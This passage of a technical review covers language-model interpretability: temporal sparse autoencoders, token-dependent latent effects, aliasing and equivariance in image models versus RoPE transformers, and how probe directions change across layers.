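In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary encoder, which processes one token at a time, and change only the training. They assume that the topic and purpose of a text change slowly, while grammar and word choice change with every token. They reserve 20% of the latents for the slow-changing, high-level information and leave the other 80% for the rest.

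Training has three goals. The high-level latents must reconstruct each activation as well as they can on their own. All the latents together must then reconstruct it more accurately, so the low-level ones learn whatever the high-level ones miss. Finally, the high-level codes of two adjacent tokens should resemble each other more than they resemble codes from other texts. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the code of a token in text i and the code of the preceding token in text j, the loss for text i is

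−log[exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …)]

and a second term makes the same comparison in the other direction. With two texts, a similarity of 0.8 within the text and 0.2 across texts gives a loss of 0.44. If both similarities are 0.8, the loss is 0.69. The comparison with other texts is important, because otherwise the high-level latents could satisfy the third goal by having the same strengths everywhere.

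On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE. Its high-level latents changed more smoothly from token to token than its low-level ones, and probes on its latents were better at identifying a text's subject. In steering tests with 30 features, Bhalla and colleagues found that the SAE balanced producing the intended concept and keeping the text coherent better.

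When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts together, some latents stayed active after the subject had changed. They suggest that the model still holds information about the earlier text. If so, a latent labelled "biology" might be better labelled "biology has come up recently". Both labels fit a latent that is active in the middle of a biology text, so a researcher also needs examples from just after the text ends to choose between them. The same problem could affect any latent that stays active for many tokens.

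Emphasizing continuity can also hide local detail. When training compared each token with a random one from the previous 25 instead of its neighbour, probes that identify which text a token came from improved by 0.11, but probes that identify parts of speech got worse by 0.10. Training also uses more memory, because every token needs its neighbour in the same batch.

### Comparing the alternatives

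Luo and colleagues trained both methods with the same number of latents and about 500 million tokens each. They added a method of their own, the persistent SAE, in which each latent has a learned memory. If aₜ is the latent's strength at token t, the reconstruction uses

hₜ = m hₜ₋₁ + (1 − m)aₜ

where m is between 0 and 1. When m is 0.9, a single activation of strength 10 contributes 1 at that token, 0.9 at the next and 0.81 at the one after. Most latents ended up with short memories. The 1% with the longest memories were nearly as useful for identifying a text's subject as latents selected with the help of subject labels.

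| Method | Parameters for Gemma-2-2B (millions) | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 75.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Temporal SAE | 75.5 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 1,111.6 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Persistent SAE | 75.5 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Temporal Feature Analysis did much worse here than in its original tests, perhaps partly because it had half as much data to train over a billion parameters. The temporal SAE's division into high-level and low-level latents didn't fully hold up either. In Pythia, the supposedly slow latents were less smooth than the fast ones, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had reported for the same model.

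Wang and colleagues go further, using SAEs that encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens instead of the activation at a single token. In one version, 34.8% of a random sample of latents represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE. But an average can't show where in the passage something happened. If a direction changed its meaning partway through, the average would mix the two meanings.

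All of these methods still give each latent the same direction at every position. They better describe when latents are active and for how long. It is still an assumption that a latent means the same thing at token 10 and token 1,000, and researchers have to test it as they would for a standard SAE.

### Where to measure a latent's effect

A latent may be active at hundreds of tokens, so an experimenter who wants to measure its effect by removing it must choose where to do so. The standard choice is the token where it is most active.

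Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the token where a latent peaks depends on the dictionary as well as the model. A second SAE trained on the same activations may have a very similar latent that peaks at a different token. If researchers compare the two latents' effects, they are also comparing two different places in the text.

To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six TopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and another six on Gemma-3-1B. Within each set, one SAE served as the baseline and each of the others differed from it in one respect:

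- two kept the latents' directions close to their starting values, one more strictly than the other
- one learned at a tenth of the speed
- one allowed 41 active latents per token instead of 82
- one saw the training texts in a different order

All six SAEs started from the same random values, so Noël could treat latents with the same number as versions of one latent. Without the shared start, latent 17 in one SAE would usually have no connection to latent 17 in another, because SAEs with different random starts share only about 30% of their latents, even if they train on the same data.

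For Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs had the same top token for only 13.9% of latents. Choosing at random among the tokens where each latent was active would have given 3.5%. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, presumably because more text contains more candidates for the top token.

Part of this disagreement may arise because the latents themselves differ between SAEs. In the baseline SAE, the median latent finished training with a cosine of only 0.23 to its starting direction, while one of the restricted SAEs held its latents at 0.80. If a latent has a cosine of 0.23 in the first and 0.80 in the second, the cosine between its two versions can be at most 0.77. The shared starting direction therefore makes the latents only partly comparable.

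As a check on this, Noël matched latents by the similarity of their directions across 15 pairs of SAEs that Google had released for Gemma-2-2B. Between 30% and 48% of matched latents had the same top token, depending on the pair. Even among matches with almost identical directions (cosine above 0.9), no more than about 60% did. The problem therefore appears in these SAEs too, but it is smaller than the six-SAE figure suggests.

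### Disagreement between dictionaries

Noël measured each latent's effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after removing it, which is zero if the probabilities don't change and positive otherwise. Noël then examined how much of the variation in effects arose because the latents' relative effects differed between SAEs. For instance, latent A might have a larger effect than latent B in one SAE and a smaller effect in another.

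When each SAE used its own top tokens, this disagreement made up 7.6% of the variance for Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% for Gemma-3-1B. Noël then measured the same latents at tokens where all six SAEs had them active. The disagreement fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. (The 0.0% means that the estimate was indistinguishable from zero, since the method replaces negative estimates with zero.)

All six versions were fairly active at the shared tokens, so choosing those tokens might have favoured agreement. A second rule, which considered every SAE's own top tokens, again gave 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B. Both rules also excluded many latents for lack of a suitable shared token. The first kept only 55% of latents for Gemma-2-2B and 35% for Gemma-3-1B.

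The improvement may also come from tokens that are sensitive to almost any change, for example because the model gives several next words similar probabilities. Removing a latent at such a token may have a large effect in all six SAEs, even if their versions of the latent have little in common. Removing unrelated directions of the same length at the same tokens would show how much of the agreement comes from this sensitivity.

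### The withdrawn conclusion

An earlier version of the study used only each SAE's own top tokens and reached a much more radical conclusion, that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Which latents mattered varied substantially from one SAE to another, so importance seemed to depend on arbitrary training choices.

Noël withdrew this conclusion after realizing that the SAEs had been compared at different places. The existing data couldn't settle the question, because only 49 of 5,436 combinations of latent and token appeared in all six SAEs. New measurements at shared tokens showed that most of the disagreement came from the choice of token. This is an example of the third cause of apparent changes in meaning, the researcher's choice of where to measure.

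In the original data, differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE accounted for 67.4% of the variance in effect, compared with 16.9% for differences between latents. The token's position in the sequence, the strength of the latent and the token's rank among that latent's top tokens together explained only 0.5% of the variation between tokens. A latent's effect at its top token is therefore a poor guide to its effect at other tokens, and there is no obvious way to correct for the difference.

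KL divergence measures only the size of a change in the output, so this doesn't mean that latents change their meaning from token to token. Shafran and Geva showed that the size depends partly on how much the context allows the output to change. To detect a change of meaning, researchers would need to remove each latent at many of its tokens and compare which words gain and lose probability or, if the latent supports copying, check that it does so everywhere.

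## What aliasing research shows and how far it applies to language models

Image recognition researchers have directly measured what happens inside a network when its input shifts. They trace many irregularities to aliasing, which occurs when a signal is sampled too sparsely and a high frequency is mistaken for a lower one. This explanation doesn't easily carry over to feature meanings that change with position in language models, because aliasing in image models mostly matters for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, and text shifts only by whole tokens.

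### Equivariance

A function f is equivariant to a shift if shifting its input has the same result as shifting its output:

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

Here T shifts the input and T′ makes the corresponding shift in the output. If a network draws a map of the cats in a photograph, shifting the photograph ten pixels left should shift the map ten pixels left. If the network only outputs the word "cat", T′ should do nothing, a special case known as invariance.

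*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) applies the definition to attention scores in language models, where it means that moving a whole sequence by s positions shouldn't change the score between any two of its tokens. This is useful in practice because software that processes several texts at once often puts blank tokens in front of the shorter ones, which gives the real text higher position numbers.

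The residual stream matters more for feature meanings. Take a passage and add k to the position number of every token, without adding any text. Write h_k(t, l) for the residual stream of the passage's t-th token after layer l. The model is equivariant to this change if

h_k(t, l) = h_0(t, l)

for every token, layer and k. Every direction then gives the same readings whatever the position numbers. Pushing along it also has the same effect, because the later layers receive the same vectors and treat them the same way. In such a model, no direction can change its meaning because of position numbers alone.

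### How aliasing breaks equivariance

Suppose a camera samples one row of an image, of width 1, at 8 evenly spaced points. The samples can represent patterns of up to 4 cycles per row, half the number of samples, which is called the Nyquist limit. A pattern above the limit produces the same samples as one below it. We can find the lower pattern's frequency by subtracting 8 until the result lies between −4 and 4, so frequency 6 appears as −2. At the sampled points, cos(2π·6x) and cos(2π·2x) both repeat the values 1, 0, −1, 0. The minus sign in −2 means that a moving pattern seems to move backwards, like a wagon wheel in an old film.

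Shifting a wave of frequency n by a distance b changes its phase by −nb turns. For frequency 6, the change should be −6b. But the network has only the samples, which look like those of a wave of frequency −2, so shifting them changes the phase by +2b. For a wave of frequency 6, that equals a shift of −b/3, which is a third of the correct distance and in the wrong direction.

| Shift | Correct phase change (turns) | Phase change after aliasing (turns) |
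|---|---|---|
| Half a sample (b = 1/16) | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| One sample (b = 1/8) | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Two samples (b = 1/4) | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Whole-sample shifts come out right despite the aliasing because a full turn leaves a wave unchanged, so −0.75 and +0.25 turns are the same phase, as are −1.5 and +0.5. In general, the two phases differ by 8b turns, which is a whole number whenever the shift b is a whole number of samples. The half-sample shift is wrong by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every sample.

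Networks also create aliasing of their own. If a layer keeps every second sample, the limit falls from 4 to 2, and frequency 3 turns into −1. Nonlinear layers create new high frequencies. Squaring a wave of frequency 3 gives

cos²(2π·3x) = ½ + ½ cos(2π·6x)

and frequency 6 is above the limit even though frequency 3 was not. ReLU has a similar effect.

### The Lie derivative

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured these failures in hundreds of trained image models. The method shifts the input by a small distance *a*, runs the network, shifts the output back by *a*, and finds how fast the result changes with *a* at *a* = 0. This rate of change, the Lie derivative, is zero if the network is equivariant.

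For example, let f multiply a signal h(x) by fixed weights w(x). Shifting the input gives h(x − a), f turns this into w(x)h(x − a), and shifting back gives w(x + a)h(x). The Lie derivative is w′(x)h(x), so f is equivariant only if the weights are the same everywhere. To get a single number, Gruver and colleagues square the length of the derivative, average it over many images and divide by the number of outputs. They call the result the local equivariance error.

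The method's main advantage is that it can attribute the error to layers. In a two-layer network, the total derivative is the second layer's own error plus the first layer's error after the second layer has amplified or reduced it. If the first layer has an error of 0.1, which the second multiplies by 5, and the second adds an error of −0.3, their contributions are 0.5 and −0.3, and the total is 0.2. Because errors can cancel, the sizes of the contributions needn't add up to the size of the total.

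Gruver and colleagues also prove how much error aliasing causes. For a one-dimensional signal that moves at speed v, the squared length of the derivative is

(2πv)² × [H₁²(Alias(1) − 1)² + H₂²(Alias(2) − 2)² + …]

where Hₙ is the strength of frequency n and Alias(n) is the frequency it appears as. Frequencies below the Nyquist limit contribute nothing. With 8 samples, frequency 6 contributes (−2 − 6)² = 64 times its squared strength. A test that moves images only by whole pixels would miss this error completely.

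### Aliasing in image models

In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear layers. A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches and turning each patch into a vector. This patch embedding was the largest source of error in the vision transformers, and the rest came about equally from normalization, MLP and attention layers. In one convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Gruver and colleagues take this as evidence that aliasing is the common cause.

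A comparison of 410 image classifiers found that more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, and that convolutional networks and transformers of the same accuracy did not differ significantly. Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, which is surprising because convolution applies the same weights at every location. Larger models, more data and better training all reduced equivariance error, often by more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing. But every type of model was less equivariant on new images than on its training images, and the gap was wider for medical images.

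Aliasing may not account for all the error in the vision transformers. Many of them add a learned position vector to each patch, and *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that this breaks equivariance by itself.

Michaeli and Soudry built a vision transformer with as little aliasing as possible. It shrinks the image in small steps and filters out high frequencies before each one. It temporarily increases the number of samples around each nonlinear function, so that the new frequencies the function creates stay below the limit until a filter removes them. It has no position vectors, and its attention compares channels (the coordinates of the vectors) instead of locations. The table compares this network with the ordinary version and with one that uses adaptive sampling, a method designed for whole-pixel shifts. The last two columns give the percentage of images that kept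 the same label after a random shift.

| Model (small version) | Accuracy | Whole-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

Adaptive sampling completely solves the problem of whole-pixel shifts but leaves much of the problem of half-pixel shifts. The alias-free model handles both with almost no loss of accuracy, though it needs more computation. The ordinary version of the model already had attention between channels, so the improvement must come from the other changes.

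The distinction between whole-pixel and fractional shifts also matters for normalization layers. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella, 2025) proves that a normalization layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts exactly when its learned weights are the same at every location, and that equivariance to fractional shifts also requires computing the standard deviation across locations. If the layer instead divides each location by that location's own standard deviation, it multiplies two signals that vary across the image, which creates new high frequencies.

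Transformers normally use this location-by-location normalization. On activations from a trained image network, Scanvic and colleagues measured an error of about 0.000000005 for whole-pixel shifts, which is just rounding error, and 0.0024 for fractional shifts (as cosine distances, where 0 means no error).

### Position in the order of channels

A convolutional network can also keep position information after global average pooling. Many of these networks end with this step, which averages each channel over the whole image and leaves a vector with no spatial layout.

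In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested this by placing small pictures in one cell of an otherwise black grid and training a network to name the cell after pooling. The network was right 100% of the time, even on a 7 × 7 grid. When they randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy fell to 21.4%. The network had encoded the location in the pattern of active channels, and shuffling scrambled that pattern.

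Islam and colleagues conclude that position information depends mainly on the order of the channels and that object identity mostly does not. On the 7 × 7 grid, shuffling the channels reduced object recognition accuracy only from 82.1% to 69.9%, but the object task had 10 possible answers and the location task had 49. The 3 × 3 grid is a fairer comparison because it has 9 locations. There, shuffling reduced accuracy by 21 percentage points for location and 9 for objects, so the difference remains but is much smaller.

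A channel that encodes "the object is on the left" is a position feature with a stable meaning, like the position-tracking latents in Gemma 2 2B.

### From pixels to tokens

Nearly all aliasing results concern fractional shifts, which don't occur in text. A word can move from position 10 to 11 but not to 10.5. An MLP block or normalization layer that processes each token separately commutes exactly with whole-token shifts, whatever frequencies it creates along the sequence. Ordinary language models also have no layer that keeps only every second token.

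In a model with RoPE, adding k to every position number leaves the model's internal vectors unchanged. The input vectors don't depend on position, so the shift doesn't affect them. If the vectors entering a layer are the same, so are the queries, keys and values before rotation. After rotation, the attention scores depend on position only through the distances between tokens, which the shift doesn't change. Attention therefore returns the same output, and so does the MLP block. Repeating this argument for each layer gives h_k(t, l) = h_0(t, l) throughout the network.

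The argument holds even if layers don't all rotate in the same way. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) lists nine recent open models that mix position-encoding methods. Gemma 4 uses different rotation speeds in different layers and rotates only some coordinates in its global layers, while some SmolLM3 layers have no position encoding. None of these differences makes an attention score depend on absolute position numbers.

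In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirm the prediction for attention scores and outputs. They shifted the position numbers of 512-token texts by 16, 64 or 256. In four RoPE models, no attention score in any layer changed by more than 4.4 × 10⁻¹² of the largest score when the arithmetic was precise enough. In four models with learned position vectors, including GPT-2, some first-layer scores changed by 42–119% of the largest score. The shift also changed 14–87% of these models' top predictions.

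They then asked 33 models to answer 3,000 questions each, with position shifts that can occur in use. The 21 models with RoPE or a distance penalty changed 40 of their 948,000 answers. The 12 with learned position vectors lost up to 52 percentage points of accuracy at a shift of 256. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) had already reported that models of this kind do worse when all positions shift.

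Models with learned position vectors can still be nearly equivariant. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found that, in most heads, the contribution of position vectors alone to attention scores depended almost entirely on distance. The large changes that Zhang and colleagues found are maxima, so a few sensitive heads could account for them.

Rounding can make a RoPE model's attention depend slightly on absolute position. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) found this effect in Llama 2 7B with bfloat16, a compact number format common in training. The difference came almost entirely from the first token and grew with the length of the text. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, bfloat16 changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points for nearly all RoPE models.

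Shifting every token by the same amount has little effect, even when the shift is fractional. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) adapted several models to accept fractional positions and found that shifting three short sentences by up to 10 positions barely changed the predictions. This follows from the formula, since (s + 0.5) − (t + 0.5) is still s − t. Changing the spacing between tokens, however, can change the output. When Marro and colleagues gave each "apple" in a list of four less than a full position, and reduced its weight in attention to match, Llama 3 8B's count fell gradually from 4 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also found that a gap of 64 positions in the middle of a prompt changed the answers of models with every type of encoding.

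These results imply that any positional polysemanticity in a RoPE model must come from the number of earlier tokens or their content, not from the position number itself. Adding text before a passage changes both, and none of the shift experiments rules out an effect from doing so.

### Wraparound in RoPE

The nearest thing to aliasing in a language model is that RoPE's rotations repeat. In a head with n coordinates, pair b turns by ω_b = 10000^(−2b/n) radians per token and returns to its starting angle after 2π/ω_b tokens. The slowest pair has b = n/2 − 1, so its period is

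2π × 10000^(1 − 2/n)

In a rotary position embedding with base 10,000, the slowest-rotating pair of coordinates has a period of about 54,400 tokens for a typical head with 128 coordinates. As the number of coordinates n grows, the period approaches 2π × 10,000, or about 62,800 tokens. In the 128-coordinate head, this pair rotates by almost the same angle for two tokens 54,400 positions apart, so its rotation doesn't distinguish their positions.

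Wraparound in RoPE makes different distances between tokens hard to tell apart, but it isn't strictly aliasing. With one sample per token, the Nyquist limit is half a turn, or π radians, per token. RoPE's fastest pair turns by only 1 radian per token, so none of its frequencies appears as another.

Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, treats the period of the slowest pair as a hard limit on the length of a text. Faster pairs repeat many times within that length, but slower pairs resolve the ambiguity. For example, a pair with a period of 10 tokens can't distinguish a distance of 3 from a distance of 13, but a pair with a period of 13 can, because it has made 3/13 of a turn at one distance and a full turn at the other. Together, the two pairs repeat only every 130 tokens. Liu argues that no slower pair exists to resolve the slowest pair's repeats, and that a model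 with base 10,000 therefore cannot tell position 0 from position 62,832.

This seems overstated, because faster pairs can resolve the ambiguity of a slower one just as well. With 128 coordinates, the second-slowest pair has a period of about 47,100 tokens. At a distance of 54,400, the slowest pair is back at its starting angle, but the second-slowest is 56 degrees past its starting angle. If the query and key have the same angles before rotation, the cosines of the four slowest pairs are 1, 0.56, −0.50 and −0.97, which nearly cancel out. Liu's plot shows the match between the two positions falling smoothly to −1 and returning to almost 1, which happens only with a single frequency. A head that relied mainly on the slowest pair could still confuse a distance of 54,400 with a distance of zero.

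Few models get near the limit. Llama 2 7B has a base of 10,000 but a context of only about 4,000 tokens. Llama 3 8B raised the base to 500,000, which gives a slowest period of about 2.6 million tokens, while its context is about 8,000. Liu also derives a much stricter limit, under which Llama 2 7B is unstable even at its normal length. That derivation assumes that small misalignments multiply from layer to layer, which is hard to justify because RoPE rotates only the queries and keys, which are temporary copies, and each layer starts again from the unrotated residual stream.

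In *Fourier Position Embedding*, Hua, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe something closer to the harmonics in image models. They argue that linear layers and activation functions damage the separate frequencies RoPE depends on, and that this makes models worse at handling texts longer than those in training. They are also concerned with how attention behaves at long distances.

Aliasing can change which token a head copies from without changing how the head represents what it copies. Suppose a head should fetch the name of the current speaker, "Mary", but wraparound makes it attend to "John" from 54,400 tokens earlier. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so the head writes John's name along the direction it always uses for John. A probe for the speaker's name will then output "John", which is an accurate reading of the model's state, but the model has the wrong speaker. A researcher who checks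 the probe only against the text might wrongly conclude that its direction has changed meaning, even though pushing along the "Mary" direction would still promote "Mary".

### Aliasing and polysemanticity

No published work appears to link aliasing to polysemanticity in language models. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), one active feature looks like weak activity in others because their directions overlap slightly. Superposition confuses features because there are too few dimensions, which somewhat resembles how aliasing confuses frequencies when there are too few samples.

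The resemblance doesn't extend to position, because the overlap between two directions has the same effect at every token. If their cosine is 0.1, a strength of 10 along one adds 1 to the reading along the other, whether at token 10 or token 1,000.

### An experiment for the residual stream

Nobody seems to have measured a Lie derivative or a similar equivariance error in the residual stream of a language model. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the method to test whether networks work at different sampling rates. The closest precedent for text is *SHAPE* (2021), which compared the internal vectors of a translation model's encoder when positions started at 0, 100, 250 or 500. When the model was trained with the paper's own method, the cosine similarity between these vectors was almost always 1.0.

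For a language model, a whole-token version of the error would be enough:

E(k, l) = average of ‖h_k(t, l) − h_0(t, l)‖² ÷ average of ‖h_0(t, l)‖²

with the averages taken over many texts and tokens. The division corrects for the growth of residual stream vectors from layer to layer. The first token needs separate treatment because its massive activations would dominate both averages.

The simplest condition adds k to the position numbers, and in a RoPE model the error should be zero apart from rounding. A more informative condition puts k tokens of unrelated text before the passage and lets the model attend to them. To separate the effect of the number of earlier tokens from that of their content, the experimenter could average h_k over many different openings of each length before computing the error. Any remaining error could still reflect something the openings share, such as being ordinary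 English, so it would be worth repeating the test with random tokens. Blocking attention to the opening on the same inputs would be a useful check on the code, because a RoPE model should then behave as if the opening weren't there.

The size of the error wouldn't show whether a direction keeps its meaning. Suppose the vectors have length 100 and the reading along a truth direction is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If a shift reverses these readings and changes nothing else, each vector moves by 2 and the error is (2/100)² = 0.0004. If the shift only adds a vector of length 30 perpendicular to the truth direction, the readings stay the same, but the error is (30/100)² = 0.09, which is 225 times as large.

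The passages should therefore contain equal numbers of true and false statements, labelled as such, so that the experimenter can compare their readings before and after each shift. The direction would seem to have a new meaning only if the readings reversed or began to track a second property, not if they were merely offset or rescaled. The experimenter would also need to push the model's activations along the direction, with and without the opening, and compare which words become more likely.

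If a reversal appeared, patching could locate its source. Replacing the vectors that enter a given layer with those from the run without an opening would show how much of the change arises before that layer. In a RoPE model, the first attention block is an obvious place to start, because the number of earlier tokens can't affect anything before that block.

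## Whether a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, but each layer has its own weights. Different components read a direction at layer 10 and at layer 40, so the two layers need not use it the same way. The invariant-subspace theorem of Saurez and colleagues compares contexts, not layers, so it doesn't show that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer.

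### What the residual stream preserves

Each layer l adds an output o(t, l) to the residual stream at token position t, which changes the stream's dot product with a direction d by d · o(t, l). A property that layer 5 writes along d stays there until a later layer writes over it. Suppose d has length 1 and the property's strength is 3. If layer 20 outputs −3d + 3d′, it erases the property from d and stores it along d′. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden backdoors in models, points out that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. Only the last layers have to fit the final matrix that produces the logits.

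Residual stream vectors grow longer with depth, so normalization can also scale down a property that no layer has overwritten, without changing what its direction means.

The effect test is harder to apply across layers than across positions. In a 40-layer model, a push at layer 10 can influence 30 later layers, while a push at layer 39 can influence only one. If the push at layer 39 does nothing, the direction may still represent the same property there as at layer 10, because the components that use it may already have run.

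### Preference probes at 20 layers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured how a probe's direction changes with depth. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which was higher the more often the model chose that task over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the residual stream at the token that ends the user's turn.

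Gilg and colleagues trained such probes at 20 layers, from layer 2 to layer 59 of 62. On tasks outside the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It peaked at 0.825 at layer 32 and then declined slowly.

The probes' directions fell into two groups. Those from layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers. Those from layers 2 to 17 were less similar to one another and nearly perpendicular to the late ones. A probe trained at any layer from about 26 onward also worked well on activations from any other layer in that range, but probes transferred poorly between the early and late parts of the network.

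Gilg and colleagues conclude that preference lies along a single axis that is stable across most of the network. That conclusion is reasonable for the late block, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the direction could still change considerably between layers.

The early block is harder to interpret. The model might represent preference along one direction in early layers and another in later ones, or the early probes might have learned something else that predicts utility, such as the task's topic. Gilg and colleagues found directions of the second kind at layer 32. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well for familiar topics, but did much worse on topics missing from their training data. If the early probes are also topic detectors,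 the two blocks aren't evidence that the preference direction changes. Testing the early probes on unfamiliar topics would help settle this.

Even in the late block, "preference" needs a qualification, because the direction seems to represent what the current persona prefers. At layer 32, harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than benign ones when Gemma acted as its usual assistant, but 1.15 higher when it was prompted to play an evil character. Lampinen and colleagues' truth direction similarly seemed to change with the role being played.

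### Similar directions and similar predictions

Cosine similarity and transfer are separate tests. Cosine compares two probes' weights, w₁ and w₂, while transfer depends on the activations too. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the two probes' readings is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ ÷ √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This equals the cosine if the activations vary equally in every direction, which they don't in practice.

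For example, suppose two coordinates of the activations are always equal. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0, but their predictions are identical. Probes with nearly the same direction can also give very different predictions. Suppose the first coordinate holds utility, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second holds unrelated noise, with a standard deviation of 30. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995, but the second picks up so much noise that their predictions have a correlation of only 0.31.

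Gilg and colleagues found a real case of the first kind. They trained a separate probe for each of seven personas at layer 32. The average cosine between probes was only 0.09, yet each probe's predictions on the other personas had an average correlation of about 0.44 with those personas' utilities. The low cosine between the early and late blocks is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the poor transfer is stronger evidence. Miscalibration can't explain the poor transfer, because adding a constant to the readings or rescaling them doesn't change a correlation. However, transfer could also fail because later layers write unrelated signals into the coordinates that an early probe reads.

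Gilg and colleagues also compared probes at three token positions: the token that ends the user's turn, the one that names the assistant's role, and the last one before the reply. On Gemma, the probes' accuracy at these positions differed by less than 0.01, while averaging over the task's own tokens worked visibly worse. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the last two positions were slightly better than the first. In Gemma's late block, probes from different positions pointed in essentially the same direction. This is limited evidence of stability across positions, since the tokens are close together and have the same function in every prompt.

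### Layers where pushing works

To test the direction's effect, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% at the most negative strength to about 99% at the most positive. When they repeated this at other layers, using each layer's own probe, most of the effect was in layers 17 to 26, and it fell sharply above layer 35. So the late block includes many layers where the direction predicts preferences well but hardly influences them.

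In a patching experiment, Gilg and colleagues gave a model the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the activation at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other. Copying it at any single layer up to layer 24 almost never changed the model's choice. At layers 28 to 34 it changed more than half of the choices, and from layer 35 it again had almost no effect, apparently because the model had finished reading the choice from this token. Steering at a later layer may fail because it comes too late, so its failure doesn't suggest that the direction's meaning has changed.

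A direction that a probe can read may also have little effect on the model's choices at any layer. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.946 with the utilities, but pushing along the direction at six layers changed the probability of choosing a task by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain.

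### The logit lens and its successors

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, offers a way to read middle layers without training a probe. It applies the model's final normalization and final matrix W_U to the vector at layer l,

softmax(W_U norm(h(t, l)))

and shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer l as it does at the end. The assumption often fails. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the results are unreliable in early layers, and the method doesn't work at all on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

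The tuned lens allows for changes of direction by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

softmax(W_U(A h(t, l) + b))

The tuned lens is trained to make its prediction at each layer as close as possible to the model's final one. Two directions at different layers then count as the same if they lead to the same output, which can hide intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country shaped like a boot, and a middle layer represents "Italy". Training rewards the lens for turning that into "Rome". Barez and colleagues warn of this problem and cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

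The two lenses can give quite different results for the same layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens mostly showed very common tokens as the top predictions of early layers, while the logit lens mostly showed tokens outside the thousand most common. The logit lens result probably means little, because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so most tokens picked at random would also come from it. The tuned lens's extra training doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to image tokens in four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and lowered it in the other three. In one model, the share fell by 31–44 points at layers 24 to 31.

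The Jacobian lens, from 2026, is closer to the effect test. A Jacobian here is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at layer l alters the vector at the final layer. The lens averages these matrices over many texts and positions and uses the average in place of the remaining layers. Directions at two layers count as the same if they have the same average effect on the output.

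The averaging reintroduces the problem of position-dependent meaning. If pushing along a direction raises the logit for "Paris" by 3 at half of the positions and lowers it by 1 at the others, the average is +1. The lens will show that the direction promotes "Paris", even though it lowers the logit at half of the positions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average Jacobian has "no reason to behave like any of its elements". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* raises a similar objection to averaging over positions where the model does very different things. That paper fitted its own lens to passages of only 128 tokens, so the average is not direct evidence about later positions.

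### Matching latents between layers

Researchers with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each layer can try to pair up latents from different layers that represent the same feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) mentions two common procedures that compare the SAEs' weights. One pairs each latent with the latent at the other layer that has the most similar direction. The other, linear assignment, finds the best set of pairs in which no latent appears twice.

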